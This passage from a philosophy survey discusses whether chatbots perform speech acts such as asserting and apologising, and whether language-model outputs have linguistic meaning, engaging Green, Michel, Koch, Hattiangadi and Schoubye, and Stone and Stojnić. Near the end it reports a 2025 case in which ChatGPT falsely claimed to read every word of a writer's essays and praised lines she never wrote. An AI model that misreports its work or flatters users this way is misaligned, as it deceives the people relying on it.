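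They reject the premise that lying is immoral in the sense the critic needs. The moral rule against lying regulates assertion but isn't part of what makes something an assertion, just as traffic laws regulate traffic but traffic could exist without them. So not all *possible* lies are immoral. If the critic means only that all *actual* lies are immoral, the premise doesn't apply to RobotCops, because they don't exist.

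This last point would fail as soon as someone built one. Green and Michel would then have to rely on their claim about moral rules, or reject the critic's assumption that machines can't be judged. They leave room for the second option, citing experiments by Markus Kneer in which people were willing to say that a robot had lied and done something wrong.

### Machine apologies

Green and Michel doubt that their strategy works for every kind of speech act. A sincere apology requires regret or remorse, and sincere sympathy also requires feeling. A machine without conscious experience has no such feelings, so its apologies would always be insincere. Some users might accept them anyway, but those who thought about it would not. An insincere apology is normally still an apology, though, so this doesn't quite show that machines can't apologise.

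In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) reach a stronger conclusion. In one of their examples, a user tells Microsoft Copilot that a wrong answer cost him $130, and Copilot replies that it is really sorry and wants to help make things right. Magnus and colleagues argue that this is at most a rote apology, like a bank's recorded "We apologize for the delay". Appropriate emotion is only one of the twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith lists for the weightiest apologies. Others include having the standing to accept blame and committing oneself to reform. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots lack the beliefs about themselves and the capacity for long-term relationships that these require. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even when the chatbot has made no mistake.

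Part of that case depends on how chatbots worked at the time. Magnus and colleagues mention that many forget a conversation once it ends, but acknowledge that better versions don't. Green and Michel's point would still apply to a machine with a perfect memory, as long as it wasn't conscious.

Pretending that a chatbot has apologised doesn't help much either. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who use chatbots engage in a kind of make-believe, through which they can still learn about the world. Magnus and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that this works for assertions. A user who pretends that a chatbot has told her when a film starts may find out when it really starts, but if she pretends that it has apologised, she normally learns nothing beyond the pretence.

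None of this rules out an apology by proxy. An airline's press officer can apologise for a cancelled flight without feeling remorse herself, and this doesn't make the airline's apology insincere. If a chatbot delivered the same apology with the airline's authority, its lack of feeling might not matter either. The apology's sincerity would depend on whether the airline regretted the cancellation and would do something about it. Green and Michel's account of proxies therefore seems to allow more than their remarks on apology suggest.

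### What a proxy has to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and it can be sanctioned by those it interacts with. A language model that has had only its initial training on text fails the first requirement, because nobody has yet trained it to be accurate. Further training may give its outputs that function, but those who interact with the model still can't sanction it.

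Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain what Butlin and Viebahn mean by sanction. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users have pressed a button enough times to report wrong readings. Users track its accuracy and it responds, but it has no interests that a bad reputation could damage, so Butlin and Viebahn conclude that it doesn't assert anything.

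This is close to Green's view that assertion is a handicap, since a speaker with no interest in its credibility risks nothing by asserting. The proxy view avoids this problem because the police department has a reputation to lose even if RobotCop doesn't. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, so they disagree with Green and Michel mainly about whether the machine itself performs the act.

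Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. A proxy who reads out a script is only a conduit for someone else's assertion, while one who is free to interpret the principal makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, and so has to meet all the usual requirements for assertion. Williams and Bayne use this distinction to pose a dilemma for the proxy view. If chatbots are conduits, the view makes them too much like talking clocks. If they are interpreters, its defenders have to show that chatbots have the abilities whose absence made the view attractive.

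RobotCop doesn't fit either description well. It has discretion, so it isn't reading a script, and when it fines a driver 20 euros, it isn't describing what the police department believes. Similarly, a lawyer with authority to settle a case uses her own judgement about the terms, and her agreement still binds her client. The dilemma therefore leaves out the kind of proxy that matters most to Green and Michel, although how much understanding such a proxy needs remains an open question.

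### Chatbots without a principal

Williams and Bayne's other objection is harder to answer. In an example from Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), which introduced the idea of proxy speech by machines, a father sends his young daughter to the shop for flour. He is clearly the principal when she asks for it, and a police department is just as clearly RobotCop's principal. But when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about the capital of Chad, it is hard to say whose assertion the answer is. The developer hasn't endorsed everything the chatbot might produce. Green and Michel's argument doesn't cover such cases.

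Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are *proto-asserters*, which have some features of asserters, or have them only to a limited degree. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today. The toddler only partly understands what she says and has little sense of the norms of assertion, but she is doing more than making noises. They argue that chatbots can defend and retract claims, and have internal states that resemble beliefs in some respects.

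Green and Michel had rejected this sort of answer when Nickel suggested that machines satisfy the conditions for speech "to a substantial degree". They wrote that promising and asserting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions" and doubted that anything could be partly a speech act. Williams and Bayne reply that a child would then have to begin asserting at some exact point. That is implausible, and their argument seems the stronger one for toddlers. It is less clear that degrees make sense when an institution backs the words, since the driver either owes the police 20 euros or doesn't.

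Neri Marsili, who has written about assertion with Green, suggests another explanation for the mixed intuitions. In the abstract of a talk for ArgLab, a research group in Lisbon, he argues that there are several conceptions of assertion, which machine utterances satisfy to different degrees. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, would instead change the theory of speech acts. Someone who receives a job offer by email may not be able to tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. If an offer requires a speaker's intention, she can't be confident that she has been offered the job. Cousens therefore proposes that an utterance's force depends on what it contributes to the "conversational score", a running record of the conversation's state.

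Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that users can't help holding the chatbot itself responsible, because speech acts create obligations to particular people and users have no other words for what a chatbot does when it "promises" or "apologises". Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that takes about a year to adapt to its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, and Alexa is only its proxy. But suppose she tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. The device isn't defective, because Amazon told her that the device would make mistakes while learning, and no engineer could have predicted this one. Löhr concludes that neither Amazon nor the engineer is responsible. People must then either broaden their concept of responsibility to include some chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or accept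 that chatbots don't really speak.

Users can't help blaming Alexa, but this doesn't show that Alexa is responsible. The oven example is also less clear than Löhr suggests. A shop can be bound by the price a shop assistant quotes even if it has warned customers that the assistant is still in training. Similarly, Amazon's responsibility for the cold food depends on what it authorised Alexa to undertake. Companionship is a better example for Löhr. If Alexa promises its owner to be more careful about the time in future, it would be strange to treat this as a promise from Amazon.

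Löhr takes Green and Michel's view to imply that Alexa hasn't said anything if nobody stands behind its utterance. But Green and Michel claim only to have found sufficient conditions for a machine to perform a speech act, and they explicitly allow that there may be others. Green later remained neutral on whether language models perform speech acts.

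## Whether the words of a language model have meaning

In August 2025, Green argued in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that a chatbot's sentences, like an actor's lines, might have their ordinary meaning even if the chatbot never asserts anything. He was responding to an article that the philosopher Steffen Koch had published there in June, and Koch replied later that year.

### "Mbwa anabweka"

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green relies on what Austin called a *phatic act*, which is more basic than a locutionary act. It consists of uttering words as words of a language, in a way sensitive to its grammar. Green's example is the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks. Someone who doesn't know what it means can still utter it in a way sensitive to the fact that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" a verb. He might show this sensitivity by agreeing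 that if "anakimbia" is also a verb, then "Mbwa anakimbia" is a sentence too. He has performed a phatic act but not a locutionary one, since he doesn't know what he is saying.

Other people can report this act by quoting it ("Mitch said, 'Mbwa anabweka'"), but not by saying that Mitch said the dog barks. Green thinks the quoted words keep their linguistic meaning. If the dog does bark, Mitch has said something true without knowing what it was, which would be mysterious if the words meant nothing when he uttered them.

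Now suppose dust settles on a countertop in the shape of the same letters. Swahili grammar had no influence on where the dust fell, so there was no phatic act, and Green concludes that there are no words on the countertop. People could give the pattern a meaning later, just as they came to use constellations to represent bears and ladles.

His argument about language models has three premises:

1. Anything that produces sentences in a way sensitive to the grammar of a language performs phatic acts.
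2. Language models produce sentences in this way.
3. Words used in a phatic act have their usual linguistic meaning.
4. So the words that language models produce have their usual linguistic meaning.

To support the second premise, Green cites Raphaël Millière's work on how models can acquire sophisticated grammatical competence from fairly modest amounts of text. Few people who have used a recent chatbot would dispute this premise. The other two are more controversial.

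Green takes no position on whether models understand language or perform speech acts. If a model produces "The bull is about to charge", he claims only that it has produced an English sentence about a bull. This claim is weaker than the one he and Michel made about RobotCop, but it also covers chatbots that have no principal.

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known opponents of this conclusion are Emily Bender and her colleagues, who in 2021 compared language models to "stochastic parrots" in a paper on the dangers of building ever larger ones. They say a model strings words together according to how likely they are to co-occur. They point out that its text is "not grounded in communicative intent" and conclude that readers who find meaning in it are under an illusion. Green lists Mallory, who treats talk with chatbots as make-believe, as another author who denies that models mean anything.

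Green replies that a lack of communicative intent shows, at most, a lack of speaker meaning. When Mitch says "Mbwa anabweka", he doesn't mean that the dog barks, but the sentence still means that. Linguistic meaning depends on how a whole community uses words, so one speaker's intentions can't create or cancel it. For example, "beg the question" used to mean only assuming what is in dispute, and it came to mean "raise the question" as well only after a great many people had misused it.

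This is a good reply to the inference, but as Green acknowledges, a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Bender and colleagues could still insist that a model's strings are not words. They could also say that they were denying only speaker meaning, in which case Green would not disagree with them. He thinks the parrot comparison makes more sense as a denial of linguistic meaning. It is also a poor comparison by his standard, because a real parrot that has learned "Mbwa anabweka" presumably can't swap in another verb, whereas a language model does this constantly.

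### Koch and the causal theory of reference

Koch wanted to answer the same critics, but started from names. According to the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke made famous, a name refers to whatever an unbroken chain of uses leads back to. Someone named a child Aristotle, and the name passed from speaker to speaker for over two thousand years. A student at the end of the chain can refer to Aristotle even if everything she believes about him is false.

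Language models learn the names they use from text that people wrote, so they may also be at the end of such chains. This would answer an objection by Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages on it without ever encountering the things the messages are about. On the causal theory, a speaker can use a name to refer to something without having encountered it.

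But Kripke added the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, so his uses of it don't refer to the emperor. Koch assumes that models have no intentions, so they seem to fail the condition too. His solution is that their design substitutes for the intention. Engineers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from, and this keeps the reference of a name constant.

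Green makes two objections to the phrase "in just the same way". First, models represent pieces of text as lists of numbers, called vectors, based on how often the pieces occur near each other in a huge body of text. People don't appear to learn words like this, and anyone who thinks they do would have to defend a disputed psychological theory. Second, models can't do everything with words that people do. The training text may include someone's description of a beach ball in front of her as red, or someone's apology. But a model without eyes can't look at a ball and describe it, and Koch himself doesn't claim that models can apologise.

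In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that neither objection affects his argument. He claimed only that engineers design models to continue existing uses of names, not that models and people process language in the same way. A speaker also doesn't need to see a thing to name it, which is one of the main attractions of the causal theory. And a person who could never apologise or warn anyone could still refer to Aristotle.

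Koch is right on both points. The phrase "in just the same way" was careless, but his argument only requires that a name keep its reference, and the differences Green lists don't undermine this. Green partly concedes this when he says that "largely the same way" might be enough.

Koch's account of why the reference stays constant is less convincing. He says people need an intention because they are free to start a new use of a name, and models aren't. But a user can tell a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon, and the chatbot will then use the name in sentences about the aardvark. So a model's design alone doesn't tie every use of "Napoleon" to the training text. Koch could say that the user has started a new chain and the chatbot has joined it, which seems correct. But he would then have to explain what makes a particular use of the name belong to one chain rather than the other,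 which in his account of human speakers is determined by the intention.

Koch's reply leaves another of Green's objections largely unanswered. The causal theory suits names, and Koch extends it to words for kinds of things, such as "tiger" or "judge". It is much less plausible for "if", "every" and "might", since nobody introduced these words by pointing at something and naming it. Sentences consist partly of such words, so an account that leaves them out can't show that a model's sentences have meaning. Green's argument applies to every word a model can use grammatically.

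### A cough and an invented name

Koch's main criticism of Green is that phatic acts themselves require intentions. Austin wrote that the speaker utters words belonging to a vocabulary "and *as belonging to*" it, and Koch takes this to mean that the speaker must intend them to belong to it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Indrek Reiland, in which a competent English speaker coughs and the cough sounds exactly like "go". Reiland says that she hasn't performed a phatic act, because she didn't have the right intentions. Koch concludes that if models have no intentions, they perform no phatic acts. If Green says that models have the relevant intentions, his argument is no longer the less controversial one.

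The cough doesn't show this, because Green requires that a speaker's grammatical competence affect the utterance, not just that she have it. An irritated throat caused the cough, and English grammar played no part in it, just as Swahili grammar played no part in the dust. Green can therefore agree that the woman said nothing, and explain why without mentioning intentions.

Koch's other example is harder for Green. John Searle imagined an American soldier, captured by Italian troops in the Second World War, who tries to pass as a German by reciting "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühn?", a line of Goethe's that he doesn't understand. Koch says this is a phatic act only if the soldier intends to produce a German sentence. Whether or not that is right, the soldier surely produced German words. But if he learned the line only as sounds, he may not know which of them are nouns, and then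 he fails Green's test. The words seem to be German because he got them, however indirectly, from German speakers, not because he understands German grammar.

Green could apply Koch's own strategy to Austin's phrase "as belonging to", in which Koch finds an intention. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention in Kripke's condition because only continuity matters. If so, design could also replace the intention in Austin's phrase. Engineers build models to produce sentences of English and other languages, and the models do so because of how people have used those languages. Koch could object that an act needs an agent, whereas a name can refer without one. Green could then drop the word "act" and keep the conclusion, which is about words.

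Koch's last objection is the most serious. Suppose he makes up a name, "Buguhajorishka", and uses it as a noun in a grammatical sentence. If someone he has never heard of happens to have that name, he still hasn't referred to that person. Grammar treats all names alike, so it can't connect a name to one bearer rather than another.

This case shows a gap in Green's first premise. Austin's definition of a phatic act mentions both vocabulary and grammar, but Green's test covers only grammar. In "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll used "toves" as a plural noun and "slithy" as an adjective, both grammatically, but neither word had an English meaning for him to preserve. The same problem arises when language models make up names, as they do when they cite books that don't exist. If a real person happens to share an imaginary author's name, the citation doesn't refer to her.

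Green could answer that he claimed only that words keep a meaning they already have. "Buguhajorishka", as Koch uses it, is a new string of sounds that happens to match someone's name, so it has no meaning to keep. This is fair, but it requires a way to tell an existing word from a new string that matches it. The obvious way is by the word's history. Mitch's "mbwa" is the Swahili word because he got it from Swahili speakers or their books, and a model's "Madrid" is the name of the city because the model got it from texts about the city.

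Green's argument therefore needs something like the causal chains he hoped to avoid. He wouldn't have to accept Koch's whole theory, since "if" can have a history of use without anyone having first named something "if". But the revised argument would extend Koch's idea from names to the rest of the language, so it would no longer be a rival to Koch's.

In 2026 Green published another paper on chatbots, "How Chatbots Could Unverstand Language", in the *Balkan Journal of Philosophy*, according to PhilPeople's *University of Connecticut Department of Philosophy* page.

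### Are the outputs meaningless?

Green and Koch both conclude that a language model's words have meaning, but they argue for this differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject that conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

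Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita says this because she thinks she sees a flying animal, but the object is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" meant. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that her concept of the animal, not of the sports equipment, caused her to say "bat".

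Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it produces "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means here. They say that readers attribute a meaning to the word by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, as they might if an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this *ersatz meaning*, and accept that people can learn a great deal through it.

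Part of their case is the technical claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only of the first step. As Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, models of the current type then compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it, so "bat" gets a different vector next to "mammal" than next to "cricket".

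Even if a model did leave the word unresolved, the sentence would still have two meanings. Green argues this about the name "Aristotle", which belongs to both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. If a model has learned from plenty of texts about each, he says, the name is ambiguous when the model produces it. A mention of the four causes or of Jackie Onassis will usually show which man is meant, though sometimes nothing will. People, too, are often ambiguous without noticing.

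Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have a more general argument, which this reply doesn't answer. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many languages, so something must determine which one a speaker is using. They think only the speaker's attitudes can do this, and that a model has none of the right kind because it is trained to predict pieces of text. The same sort of network can be trained on brain scans or proteins, and nothing inside it indicates what the data represent. They imagine a language, English*, with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on it would plausibly end up with exactly the same internal settings as one trained on English.

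If Green relied on grammar alone, English* would refute him, for much the same reason as "Buguhajorishka", but it is no problem for a view that also takes history into account. Two identical photocopiers can produce text in different languages because they copied different books. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, because Carson had the necessary intentions and the copier preserved her text. So they allow that a machine without intentions can produce meaningful text, as long as it preserves meaning that people gave to its input.

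It is still disputed whether language models preserve enough for their words to have meaning. They recombine words into new sentences rather than copying texts, and they sometimes produce falsehoods. But recombined words normally keep their meaning, and a sentence has to mean something to be false.

### Or meaningful already?

Stone and Stojnić begin with a case from 2025, in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its output included assurances that it was reading "every word" and praise for lines she had never written. Critics rightly call these statements false. Stone and Stojnić point out that the statements can be false only if they mean something, so one can say that a chatbot's output has meaning without praising the chatbot.

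They set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- Chatbot output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if whatever produced it has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the claim that the output is meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever instead credit chatbots with intentions and beliefs, and want to rework the philosophy of language to account for them. Stone and Stojnić argue that meaning doesn't require communicative intentions, even when people are speaking. A doctor who means to remind his child about a school test might accidentally text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. His message was meaningful even though he didn't intend to tell her anything.

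Green agrees with Stone and Stojnić about this, which puts him much closer to them than to Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They also explain what makes a sound or string one word and not another, which his argument does not. English has two words "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for a loud noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. Which word a speaker utters depends on which entry in her mental vocabulary produced the sound, and on which history that entry belongs to. Stone and Stojnić think something similar can happen in a language model, because training sorts the occurrences of "racket" into groups according to the words around them.

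They support this with slips of the tongue. Someone who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" because related words compete while she is speaking. She utters "bat" without intending to, so uttering a particular word does not require intending to utter it. This helps Green against Koch, but not decisively, because she did intend to speak English, and Koch thinks a phatic act requires that more general intention.

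Stone and Stojnić also claim more than Green does about how context affects meaning. They take ChatGPT's phrase "those pieces", from its conversation with Guinzburg, to refer to her essays, and they deny that this depends on an intention to refer to them. Green's example is "The metal is not warm enough", which means one thing if the speakers are keeping a plate of food warm and another if they are working iron. He doesn't expect a model to settle such questions, because that would mean attributing goals and projects to it, but the people using the model often can.
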